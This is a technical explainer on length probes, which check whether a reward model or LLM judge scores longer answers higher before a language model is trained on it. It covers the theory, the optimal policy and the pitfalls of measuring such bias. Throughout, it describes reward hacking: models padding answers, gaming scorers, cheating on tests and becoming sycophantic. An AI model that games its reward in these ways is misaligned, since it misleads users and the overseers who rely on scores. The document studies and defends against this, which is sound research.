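# Response length and proxy reward as a test for exploitable training objectives in language models

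## What the length probe measures and what it is meant to find

Developers of language models often finish training by having the model write answers, giving each answer a numerical score, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score stands in for what people want from an answer, which no program can measure directly. If longer answers get higher scores, the model may learn to write more without answering any better. A length probe measures how the score varies with response length, and researchers use it to look for this weakness before training a model on the score.

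*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates length bias with two answers to a question about the health benefits of regular exercise. The first takes ten words to state that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The second makes the same three points in 41 words, with phrases such as "muscular fortification through resistance training". A scorer with length bias gives the second answer the higher mark. One such pair proves little, but if a scorer's marks rise with length over thousands of responses, does that correlation reveal an exploitable objective, meaning a score that a model can raise, by behaviour within its reach, without giving people more of what they want?

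### Where the score comes from

The policy is the model being trained. Given a prompt x, it generates a response y with probability π(y | x), one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The true reward is the quality the designers want from the response. They can rarely observe it, so they train the policy on a proxy reward r(x, y), which comes from a reward model, an LLM judge, a written rubric or an automatic checker.

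A reward model is a neural network, usually a language model with a small extra layer, that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. An annotator, human or AI, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better, and training adjusts the network until its scores predict such choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

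The left side is the probability that the annotator picks y₁ over y₂. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for y₁ gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. The formula also doesn't include the annotator's reasons for choosing. If annotators favour thorough answers, and thorough answers tend to be long, the network can improve its predictions by giving higher scores for length itself.

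An LLM judge is a language model that grades responses according to a prompt. Lambert reprints an influential judge prompt from the chat evaluation MT-Bench. The prompt lists depth and level of detail among the factors to consider, then a few lines later instructs the judge, "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." These instructions are hard to reconcile when the more detailed answer is also longer.

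Some judges work from a rubric, a written guide that ties each score to a description. *Libra* (2025) uses one that rates correctness from 0 to 4. A 4 requires that no necessary detail is missing, while a 3 allows a small amount of missing information. A longer answer has more chances to include every necessary detail, so even a sensible rubric can produce scores that rise with length.

An automatic checker replaces judgement with a rule. For a mathematics problem, it extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with the known one; for code, it runs tests. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) uses a rule-based reward partly to avoid the reward hacking associated with neural reward models. Such a reward is narrow, because a check on the final answer ignores how the policy reached it.

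### How the score changes the policy

Much of the early work on training from human feedback used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the scorer scores them. A second network, the value function, predicts the reward, and the advantage is the actual reward minus the predicted one. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. To limit how far one batch can move the policy, PPO stops pushing a token's probability further once it has shifted past a set ratio in the direction the advantage favours.

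Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, does without the value function. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four responses to one prompt score 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.4, so the response that scored 0.8 gets an advantage of about +1.6, the one that scored 0.1 gets about −1.2, and the one that scored 0.4 gets zero. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage, including the tokens in a paragraph that added nothing.

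Developers usually restrain both algorithms with a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the starting model. In the form that Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give for training on human preferences, the policy maximises

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the frozen starting model, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence averages log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own responses, so a response that the trained policy produces ten times as often as the starting model did receives a penalty of about 2.3β. A large β keeps the policy's behavior, including its response lengths, close to the starting model's, and a small β lets it move further away to increase reward. Some experiments omit the penalty, and *Which Loopholes Get Found?*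 (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) trains its policies without one.

### Reward hacking and the case for early checks

Reward hacking happens when training raises the proxy reward while the true reward stalls or falls. Wang and colleagues describe how it typically develops. At first, responses with a high proxy reward tend to be good. As optimization pressure increases, the policy shifts towards kinds of response that were rare in the scorer's training data. The scores of these responses depend mainly on surface features that used to accompany quality. Padding is one of the easiest of these features to produce.

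Reward hacking differs from overfitting, as Lambert points out. A model that overfits has memorised its training examples and does badly on new examples of the same task. A policy that hacks its reward may score very well on prompts it has never seen, because it has learned what the scorer rewards. Testing it on held-out prompts with the same scorer will therefore miss the problem.

An objective can be exploitable before any training starts, because exploitability depends on the scorer and the behaviour the policy can produce. Reward hacking occurs if the policy learns to exploit the objective during training. A length probe is appealing because it is meant to detect exploitability before then, and it requires only scoring some responses.

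That matters because hacks are hard to remove once they have been rewarded. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) describes exploits growing from simple metric-gaming into deliberate cheating on tests, and notes that each success during training strengthens the tendency in later versions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts a milder case, in which a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality also favoured metaphors about goblins and gremlins. Staff first saw the pattern clearly after the launch of GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.5 had already begun training by the time they found the cause. They found it by comparing scores for outputs on the same task with and without the creature words. A length probe makes much the same comparison, using token count instead of creature words.

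### The probe in its simplest form

The procedure takes a scorer, a set of prompts and a policy to sample from. For each prompt, the researcher draws several responses, scores each one and counts its tokens. The researcher then computes the Pearson correlation between score and length among the responses to each prompt, and averages these correlations over prompts. This average is called the within-prompt correlation and lies between −1 and +1. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses groups of eight responses. Researchers have assembled this practice piecemeal across several studies, and it is not a standard method with an established name.

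If the four responses that scored 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8 in the earlier example are 50, 100, 150 and 200 tokens long, the correlation between score and length is 0.88, even though the 150-token response scored below the 100-token one. Pearson's formula multiplies each response's standardised score by its standardised length and averages the products. In GRPO, the standardised score is exactly the advantage, so a positive correlation within a group means that longer responses in that group tend to have higher advantages. The correlation doesn't show whether length itself or something that comes with length earned the score.

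Pooling the responses to all prompts gives a correlation that is easy to compute but hard to interpret, because prompts differ in the length they need and may also differ in how generously the scorer marks their responses. A yes-or-no question, for example, needs a shorter response than a request for a travel itinerary. The annotation guide in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) notes that two responses of the same length can count as verbose or succinct depending on the prompt. Scores may not be comparable across prompts because a Bradley–Terry reward model is trained on comparisons between responses to the same prompt. It could add ten points to the score of every response to a travel prompt and fit the annotators' choices equally well. Computing the correlation within each prompt removes both kinds of difference.

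### Four claims that need different evidence

Reward can correlate with length at 0.88 without length causing reward. Length can cause reward without training making responses longer, and training can make responses longer without lowering their true quality.

A correlation between reward and length describes how a scorer rates a particular set of responses, so scoring that set is enough to establish it. Researchers call this fixed set of prompts and responses the audit distribution. The same scorer may give a different correlation on different responses. The correlation also does not necessarily reflect a flaw in the scorer, since longer answers may contain more of what the user needed. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) cautions that, in its own comparison of sampled answers, a judge that picks the longer ones may simply be picking the better ones.

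Length bias means that length itself affects the reward, and testing for it takes an intervention. The researcher changes the length of a response, keeps the relevant content fixed and scores both versions. Bharadwaj and colleagues build such pairs because a correlation can mix the effects of several features. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, say that length should make no difference to the reward only when the correctness of the answer stays the same. A reward model that gives a correct answer a lower score for being long also fails this standard.

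It is hard to change an answer's length while keeping its content fixed. The 41-word answer about exercise mentions jogging, cycling and a daily minimum of 30 minutes, none of which appear in the ten-word version, and its vocabulary is stiffer. A scorer could respond to any of these differences. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) notes that rewriting an answer may disturb its fluency or style, but that separately sampled answers are difficult to match for quality. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tightens the test by using both expansions that add no new facts and truncations that remove real content. A judge that responds only to length should favour the longer text in both sets, while one that responds to quality should favour it only where the cut removed something useful.

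A scorer with a proven length bias will not necessarily lengthen responses in training. To find out whether it does, researchers train a policy against the scorer and track the policy-induced distribution, meaning the responses the policy then produces. These often do get longer. But a pattern becomes more common only if the policy produces it and the judge rewards it, a premise on which Lyu and colleagues base their account of how a policy finds a flaw. If a policy's responses to each prompt are all about the same length, a length bias has little effect. A strong KL penalty or a cap on tokens can also hold length down, and the policy may find some other feature that raises the score faster. Responses can also grow under a scorer with no length bias, if working through a problem at greater length produces more correct answers.

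Testing the claim that training will lower true quality requires a measure of quality that the policy did not train on, such as human ratings or a stronger independent judge, taken at several points in the run. A single comparison at the end can mislead, because quality may rise for a while before it falls. The choice of evaluator matters just as much, because if the evaluator also favors long answers, as the scorer does, a policy that has only learned to pad its answers will appear to have improved. Singhal and colleagues warn that the simulated human preferences they use as a downstream check may themselves have a length bias.

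## What a length correlation implies in theory

If training always found the policy that maximises its objective, we could calculate how long the trained model's responses would be from the scorer's marks on the starting model's responses. Real training only approximates that policy, but the exact case has a short derivation and shows that length and quality depend on different covariances.

### The policy that training aims for

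For a prompt x, the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective is

π_β(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The numerator is a response's starting probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof that π_β maximizes the training objective. For any policy π, the objective equals β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_β). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π is π_β and positive otherwise, so every other policy does worse.

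Now write η = 1/β for the strength of optimisation. At η = 0 the policy is the starting one, and as η grows the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring responses. Let f be any measurable feature of a response, such as its token count. Its mean under the optimal policy is

E_η[f] = E_ref[f · exp(ηr)] / E_ref[exp(ηr)]

Differentiating either exponential with respect to η brings down a factor of r, and the quotient rule then gives

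dE_η[f] / dη = E_η[f · r] − E_η[f] · E_η[r] = Cov_η(f, r)

The rate at which a feature's mean changes is therefore its covariance with the proxy reward across the current policy's responses to that prompt. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves this as a lemma. The paper is about sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's false beliefs, but the lemma holds for any bounded feature.

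If f is the token count, mean length at first rises whenever longer responses from the starting policy tend to score higher. If f is the proxy reward r, the covariance becomes a variance, which is never negative, so stronger optimisation never lowers the mean proxy reward. If f is the true reward R, its mean changes at the rate Cov(R, r), which doesn't involve length. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) concludes that over any range of optimisation strength where the proxy reward varies between responses and Cov(R, r) is zero or negative, the mean proxy reward rises while the mean true reward stays flat or falls.

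### Covariance and the probe's correlation

The length probe gives a correlation, and the derivation calls for a covariance. The two are related by

Cov(length, r) = correlation × standard deviation of length × standard deviation of r

For a single prompt, the correlation and covariance between length and reward have the same sign but can differ greatly in size. The earlier group of four responses has a correlation of 0.88 and a covariance of 12.5, so mean length initially grows by 12.5 tokens per unit of η. Responses of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens that score 1, 2, 3 and 4 have a similar correlation of 1 but a covariance of 125, so their mean length initially grows ten times as fast.

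Averaged over several prompts, the correlation and the covariance between length and score can even have opposite signs. Suppose that on one prompt the correlation is 0.8, with standard deviations of 10 tokens for length and 0.5 points for score. On another, the correlation is −0.2, with standard deviations of 200 tokens and 1 point. The average correlation is +0.3, but the covariances are 4 and −40, which average −18, so mean length over the two prompts starts to fall. Shapira and colleagues' condition for a feature to become more common across a set of prompts is a positive average covariance. GRPO rescales each group's scores, which removes the effect of their spread, but the spread of lengths still matters.

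The derivation also gives another reason to measure within prompts, independent of how annotators' comparisons train a reward model. Adding an amount b(x) to the score of every response to prompt x multiplies both the numerator of π_β and Z(x) by exp(b(x)/β). The two factors cancel, so the optimal policy doesn't change. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that some common measures of how far a reward relies on a feature do change under such a shift.

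The pooled correlation is one of the measures that change when a constant is added to every score on one prompt. Suppose one prompt has responses of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens that score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a second has responses of 500, 600, 700 and 800 tokens with the same scores. The correlation within each prompt is 1, and the pooled correlation is 0.49. Subtracting ten points from every score on the second prompt changes the pooled correlation to −0.75, and adding ten points instead changes it to 0.96. The trained policy and the within-prompt correlations are the same in all three cases.

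Doubling every reward score has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β, as Lamparth and colleagues note, but it doesn't change the correlation between score and length. Two reward models with identical length correlations can therefore lengthen responses by very different amounts at the same β.

### One length correlation, three outcomes for quality

Suppose the starting policy answers a prompt in one of four equally likely ways, with responses of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens and proxy rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The mean length is 250 tokens. At β = 1 the formula multiplies the four probabilities by e, e², e³ and e⁴. Dividing by Z then gives probabilities of about 3%, 9%, 24% and 64%, which raise the mean length to about 349 tokens.

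None of this depends on how good the responses are. The table shows the mean true reward under three assumptions about their quality, listed from the shortest response to the longest.

| | Start | β = 2 | β = 1 | As β goes to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 250 | 308 | 349 | 400 |
| True rewards 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 3.08 | 3.49 | 4 |
| True rewards 1, 2, 2, −3 | 0.5 | −0.38 | −1.25 | −3 |
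| True rewards 1, 3, 4, 2 | 2.5 | 2.62 | 2.53 | 2 |

With true rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, longer responses are better and training does what the designers want. With 1, 2, 2 and −3, the longest response is harmful, perhaps because it adds dangerous advice, and quality falls from the start. With 1, 3, 4 and 2, extra detail helps up to 300 tokens and is padding beyond that. As β falls, quality improves a little, peaks near β = 2, and drops below its starting value once β is under about 0.9.

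The length correlation is 1 in all three cases, but the covariance between true and proxy reward under the starting policy is 1.25 in the first, −1.5 in the second and 0.5 in the third. To tell the first two cases apart, a researcher would have to rate the quality of the four responses, and a few reliable ratings would be enough. The third case is harder because its covariance starts positive and turns negative only as the policy changes.

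### Almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of when a proxy is safe to optimise. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the average of one reward while lowering the average of the other. If no switch does this, the rewards are unhackable, and improving the proxy within that set cannot reduce the true reward.

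They illustrate the definition with a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom may lead the robot to neglect the kitchen, but it is unhackable because a higher proxy score never means fewer clean rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because cleaning the attic alone scores 1, while cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer, scores 0.

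Unlike the robot's policies, which are fixed lists of rooms, a language model's policy is a set of probabilities, and this makes the definition extremely strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that on the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if one gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies in exactly the same order. For the four responses above, the second condition requires the proxy to equal the true reward multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

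A proxy can fail this test while ranking every response correctly. In this example, the proxy rewards are still 1, 2, 3 and 4, but the true rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 5. One policy splits its probability evenly between the 200-token and 400-token responses, so its mean proxy reward is 3 and its mean true reward is 3.5. Another gives the 300-token response 90% of the time and the 400-token response 10% of the time, so its mean proxy reward is 3.1 and its mean true reward is 3.2. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable. However, KL-regularised training on this proxy would never make that change. It steadily shifts probability towards higher-scoring responses, which are also the better ones, so the mean true reward rises at every β.

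The theorem still applies when the set is restricted to good policies, because it covers any set that contains all the small variations around some policy. The set of policies within a small margin of the best proxy score qualifies, and so does the set of nearly deterministic policies. Finite sets are an exception. As long as two of the policies in a finite set behave differently, some proxy exists that is unhackable and neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. But gradient training adjusts probabilities continuously rather than choosing from a finite set.

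Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward as evidence of hackability, though training on the proxy would be unlikely to find that policy. They also stress that hackability is far from guaranteeing hacking. They suggest softening the definition by ignoring reversals that reduce true reward only slightly, or by weighting reversals by how likely training is to encounter them.

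### Hacking relative to a starting policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead starts from the idea that a designer usually picks a proxy because it tracks the true goal in familiar behaviour. In one example, a designer who wants shorter commutes rewards a fleet of self-driving cars for the average speed of traffic, because among human drivers higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The trained cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves fast but the cars on the ramps never arrive.

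Their definition of reward hacking has two parts. First, the reward function must be a correlated proxy, meaning that its correlation with the true reward, here written ρ, is positive over the behaviour of a base policy, such as human driving or the language model before training. Second, a policy optimised for that proxy must achieve a lower true reward than the base policy did. The first condition excludes implausible proxies. For example, training a model on the negative of the true reward gives bad results but does not count as reward hacking.

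Under this definition, hacking is impossible when the true rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4, because ρ is 1. With 1, 3, 4 and 2, ρ is 0.4, and the proxy is hackable because a policy that always gives the longest response earns a true reward of 2 instead of the original 2.5. With 1, 2, 2 and −3, ρ is −0.65, so the score does not qualify as a proxy. The broader definition of reward hacking has no such condition, so it includes this last case, which is arguably the one a developer would most want to catch.

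A length probe constrains ρ, the correlation between proxy reward and true reward, but does not measure it. Let c be the correlation between proxy reward and length, and a the correlation between true reward and length. If all three correlations are measured on the same responses, ρ must lie within √((1 − c²)(1 − a²)) of c · a. When c is 0.8 and a is 0, ρ is at most 0.6. When c is 0.8 and a is 0.5, ρ can be anything from −0.12 to 0.92. A strong length correlation is therefore evidence against the proxy only when there is also evidence that length is a poor guide to true reward on those prompts.

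Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the change in true reward. It depends on ρ, on the gain in proxy reward and on the χ² divergence, which averages π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) − 1 over the trained policy's responses. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen the bound by asking for the worst case. They consider every reward function that has correlation ρ with the proxy under the starting policy, and find the one that makes a given policy look worst. If G is the gain in mean proxy reward, and both gains are in units of standard deviation under the starting policy, then

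gain in true reward ≥ ρ · G − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − G²)

The quantity χ² − G² measures the part of the policy's change that is not proportional to the proxy score. When optimisation is weak, the exponential factor in π_β is nearly linear in r, this remainder is close to zero, and the true reward rises by about ρ · G. As optimisation gets stronger, the remainder grows until the bound no longer guarantees a gain. For true rewards of 1, 3, 4 and 2, the bound at β = 1 guarantees a gain of 0.026 standard deviations, which is almost exactly the actual gain. At β = 0.5 the bound is −0.23 standard deviations, and the mean true reward falls by about that much, to 2.25.

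Both groups turn their bounds into training methods. Laidlaw and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one based on χ², which penalises rare responses much more heavily. For a response that has become 1,000 times as likely as it was, the logarithm inside the KL divergence is 6.9, and the corresponding χ² term is 999. They tested this on a language model, using a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The starting policy had a median true reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty cut it to 9.16, while training with the best-tuned KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and training with χ² raised it to 16.94. The difference between the KL and χ² results is smaller than the variation between KL runs with different random seeds, so the experiment is stronger evidence for using a penalty than for choosing χ² over KL. The large reward model was also an imperfect substitute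 for true reward, since the researchers found that a policy could hack it under enough optimisation pressure.

Liu and colleagues train the policy directly against the worst case. In five test environments, their policies had higher worst-case reward than policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. In a second version, they assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the worst case can be read as a list of weights. Both methods need a value for ρ. Neither helps with responses that the starting policy never produces, because the correlation doesn't constrain the true reward of those responses, which could be arbitrarily bad.

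### Exploitability as a matter of degree and reach

If nearly every proxy is hackable in the strict sense, a developer learns very little from finding that a particular reward model is exploitable. It is more useful to know how much true reward the policy could lose in training and how far it would have to move to lose that much. With true rewards of 1, 3, 4 and 2, a policy can lose at most half a point by maximising the proxy, and it loses nothing until β is below about 0.9. With 1, 2, 2 and −3, it loses up to 3.5 points, starting immediately.

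Under π_β, a response that starts out a million times less likely than another becomes equally likely when its score is higher by β · ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8β. That is 13.8 points at β = 1, which is enormous on the scale of these examples, but only 1.4 points at β = 0.1. A flaw that appears only in responses the starting policy rarely produces can therefore be harmless at one β and dominant at another.

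Training can reinforce padding from the start, because most language models already produce answers of varying length to the same prompt. That makes length a sensible feature to check early. The responses in the check should come from the policy about to be trained, because the exploits that training can find depend on the starting policy.

### Where the calculation stops being reliable

The covariance gives the slope at one policy, and training changes the policy. In the four-response example, the initial slope of 125 tokens per unit of η would put the mean length at 375 tokens when β = 1. The actual mean is 349, because the covariance shrinks to about 62 as probability shifts to the longest response. Shapira and colleagues show that, for a step of any size, the change in a feature's mean equals its covariance under the starting policy with the weight exp(ηr)/Z. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026)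 gives the same identity for the true reward. This exponential weight depends heavily on the highest scores, while an ordinary correlation treats the whole range evenly.

Shapira and colleagues warn that a few rare responses with extreme scores can reverse the direction of change. This can happen to mean length. Suppose the example also has a fifth response, 50 tokens long, with a proxy reward of 9 and a starting probability of 1%, while the other four share the remaining 99% equally. The length correlation is then 0.76. Mean length rises from 248 tokens to 261 at β = 2, as the correlation would suggest, but falls to 112 at β = 1, because the fifth response then has 79% of the probability. A probe that samples eight responses would miss the fifth one about 92% of the time, and would then give a correlation of 1.

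Real optimisers also don't follow the ideal path, along which each response gains or loses probability in proportion to its own advantage. A neural network can't adjust each response's probability separately, because all the probabilities depend on the same parameters. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the change in a response's probability during training with automatically checked rewards. That change depends on a weighted sum of the advantages of many responses, including responses to other prompts, plus noise from the choice of batch. Training on essay questions, where long answers score well, could therefore lengthen answers to factual questions on which length and score are unrelated. Runs without a KL penalty are even further from the ideal derivation, because they have no fixed β to put into the formula.

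Some evidence suggests that the sign of the covariance still predicts the direction of change after a finite amount of optimisation, though it concerns agreement with the user rather than length. Shapira and colleagues took questions that contained a user's mistaken belief, generated 64 responses to each that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the endorsing responses had the higher average score. They then used best-of-N selection, which samples N responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where endorsement had scored higher and decreased on the others. The original scores came from responses by a different model, so the prediction carried over from one model to another.

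Best-of-N can produce the same rise and fall in quality as training with a KL penalty. For the four responses with true rewards of 1, 3, 4 and 2, the mean true reward is 2.5 with one sample, 2.75 with two, 2.56 with four and 2.20 with eight, while mean length rises throughout. But best-of-N doesn't change the model's parameters, so Shapira and colleagues' selection test doesn't show how reliable the sign is when gradient updates on one prompt also change responses to others.

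## Measuring the correlation in fixed reward models and judges

The derivation of how training changes length uses the covariance between length and score over one policy's responses to one prompt. Few published audits measure exactly this covariance. Audits differ in whose responses they score and how they summarise the scores, and these choices can change the size or even the sign of the correlation.

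### Choosing and scoring the responses

A researcher who samples from the policy about to be trained should also use the sampling settings that training will use. Singhal and colleagues drew their eight responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.9 (temperature controls how much the samples vary) and capped each at 256 tokens. A cap like this can distort the correlation. Responses that reach it all have the same length and break off mid-sentence, so a scorer that gives lower scores to unfinished answers will appear to penalize long ones.

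Many audits instead score existing responses from a benchmark or preference dataset. This makes reward models easy to compare, but the lengths reflect whichever people or models wrote the responses, and the policy may write quite differently.

Adding prompts usually helps more than adding responses per prompt. Even when score and length are unrelated, the correlation among eight responses to one prompt has a standard deviation of about 0.38, so a single prompt is very weak evidence. Averaging over 500 prompts brings the standard error below 0.02. With two responses per prompt, each correlation is either +1 or −1, and the average is the share of prompts on which the longer response scored higher minus the share on which the shorter one did.

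An LLM judge that grades on a short scale may give all eight responses the same score, which leaves the correlation undefined for that prompt. Suppose this happens on 60 prompts out of 100, and the correlations on the other 40 average 0.5. Leaving out the tied prompts gives an overall average of 0.5, while counting them as zero gives 0.2. The lower figure is closer to the signal GRPO would train on, because every advantage is zero when a group's rewards are identical.

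Judges that compare two answers need to see each pair in both orders. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, asked four LLM judges to choose between two summaries, then swapped the summaries and asked again. Depending on the judge and the prompt layout, the judges chose the same slot both times for 24% to 53% of pairs, so their preferred summary changed with the order. If longer answers appear first more often, a preference for the first slot will look like a preference for length. In *Judging the Judges*, the longer answer came first in 34 of 50 padded pairs, so a judge that always chose the first answer would have picked the longer one 68% of the time. The judges in that study showed almost no position bias, but researchers can't assume the same of other judges.

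The measured difference in length also depends on the unit. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used reward models of two sizes to select responses. The selected responses averaged 752 characters and 170 tokens with the larger models, and 763 characters and 183 tokens with the smaller ones, a difference of 1% in characters and 8% in tokens. Tokens suit a probe meant to predict training, because training limits and length penalties usually count tokens. Characters make it easier to compare models that divide text into tokens differently, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses them. Some researchers take the logarithm of length, which treats an increase from 50 to 100 tokens like one from 200 to 400.

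### Why pooled correlations mislead

Suppose a scorer rates two responses to each of two prompts. On the first prompt, a 50-token response scores 2 and a 100-token response scores 1. On the second, a 400-token response scores 6 and a 500-token response scores 5. The correlation between length and score over all four responses is about +0.90, but within each prompt it is −1.

The pooled correlation is high because the second prompt has longer responses and higher scores. The policy can't exploit that difference, because the prompts are given to it. If the two responses to each prompt start out equally likely, the optimal policy at β = 1 shortens the mean response from 75 to about 63 tokens on the first prompt, and from 450 to about 427 on the second. A developer who relied on the pooled correlation would have expected responses to get longer.

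The same conflict occurs with real reward models. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published correction that estimates how scores vary with length across a set of responses and subtracts the trend. On AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions, the correction cut the average size of the pooled correlation across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, four of the five models ended up with negative correlations, three of them further from zero than before. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five ended up with positive ones. A developer who looked only at the pooled AlpacaEval result would have concluded that the length dependence was almost gone.

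A researcher can also subtract each prompt's mean length and mean score from its responses, then compute a single correlation over the pooled differences. The result can differ in sign from the average of the per-prompt correlations, which gives every prompt equal weight. In the earlier example of two prompts with correlations of 0.8 and −0.2, the average is +0.3, but the pooled correlation is −0.16 because lengths vary far more on the prompt with the negative correlation. The pooled correlation has the same sign as the average covariance, and therefore as the initial change in mean length under the optimal policy.

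### Ranks, intervals, other features and curves

Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Spearman's replaces each length and score with its rank, so it equals 1 whenever scores rise with length, however unevenly. If responses of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens score 1, 2, 3 and 20, Spearman's correlation is 1 and Pearson's is 0.83. Spearman's is less sensitive to one extreme score, and taking logarithms of length doesn't affect it. But training depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, so Pearson's is closer to the quantity in the theory.

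Either correlation needs a confidence interval, which should treat each prompt, rather than each response, as an independent observation. Responses to the same prompt share a topic and often a typical length. A standard method is to bootstrap over prompts. The researcher draws prompts at random, with replacement, until the new sample has as many prompts as the original, and keeps all the responses to each prompt together. The researcher then computes the correlation in a few thousand such samples and takes the middle 95% of the values as the interval. Drawing individual responses instead can make the interval much too narrow. If the eight responses to each prompt were identical in length and score, 100 prompts would supply 100 independent observations rather than 800, and the correct interval would be almost three times as wide as one based on individual responses.

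Length also tends to rise with other features that a scorer may reward. *Debiasing Reward Models* counts several of them, including paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and the share of the response's words that appear in the prompt. A regression can estimate how much each feature predicts the score when the others are held constant. Suppose that, within prompts, score has a correlation of 0.6 with length and 0.7 with the amount of bold text, and length and bold text have a correlation of 0.8. A regression on both gives standardised coefficients of about 0.11 for length and 0.61 for bold text, so bold text accounts for most of the correlation between length and score.

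Training can change response length even when the coefficient on length is small. The initial change in mean length depends on the plain covariance between length and score, so rewarding bold text would still lengthen responses if bold text usually comes with more words. The regression also accounts only for measured features. Adding a count of relevant facts, for example, would help separate useful detail from padding, but facts are much harder to count than formatting marks.

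A linear regression can miss a relationship that isn't a straight line. If responses of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 tokens score 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, the correlation is zero, even though a 100-token response could score higher if it were longer. To reveal such a pattern, researchers can sort responses into narrow bands of length, often 20 or 25 tokens wide, and plot the average score in each band. They can first subtract each prompt's mean score and mean length to keep differences between prompts out of the curve.

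### How reward models came to exaggerate length

The best-known measurements come from Singhal and colleagues, who trained reward models on three datasets, starting from a seven-billion-parameter language model. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to open questions. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as better. RLCD contains dialogues for which a language model was instructed to write good and bad replies.

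| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-prompt correlation between length and score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of labels that favour the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy on held-out labels | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |

The correlations are much stronger than expected from the labels. If length and score were jointly normal, correlations of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 would mean that the longer of two responses scored higher about 76%, 69% and 73% of the time. The comparison is rough because the labels describe answers in the datasets and the correlations describe fresh samples, but all three reward models seem to have amplified a modest tendency in the labels to favour longer answers. The amplification was greatest on WebGPT, where that tendency was weakest and the reward model was least accurate.

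The correlation between response length and reward can be negative. It was about −0.3 for a reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained to recognise harmless answers, probably because a short refusal is often the safest reply. PPO against this model did not lengthen responses.

To find out why the other reward models favoured length so strongly, the researchers trained them for five epochs (passes through the data). For each comparison, they recorded how far the reward model scored the preferred answer above the rejected one, and averaged this margin over all epochs except the first. Most margins were close to zero, so the reward models had learned little from most comparisons. The researchers then grouped the comparisons by margin and calculated how often people had preferred the longer answer. People had usually preferred the longer answer when the margin was large and positive, and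 the shorter one when it was large and negative, meaning that the reward model was confidently wrong.

Singhal and colleagues conclude that a few easy examples, in which the longer answer is better, dominate training. The reward model learns little else from the data, so it also favors longer answers in harder comparisons.

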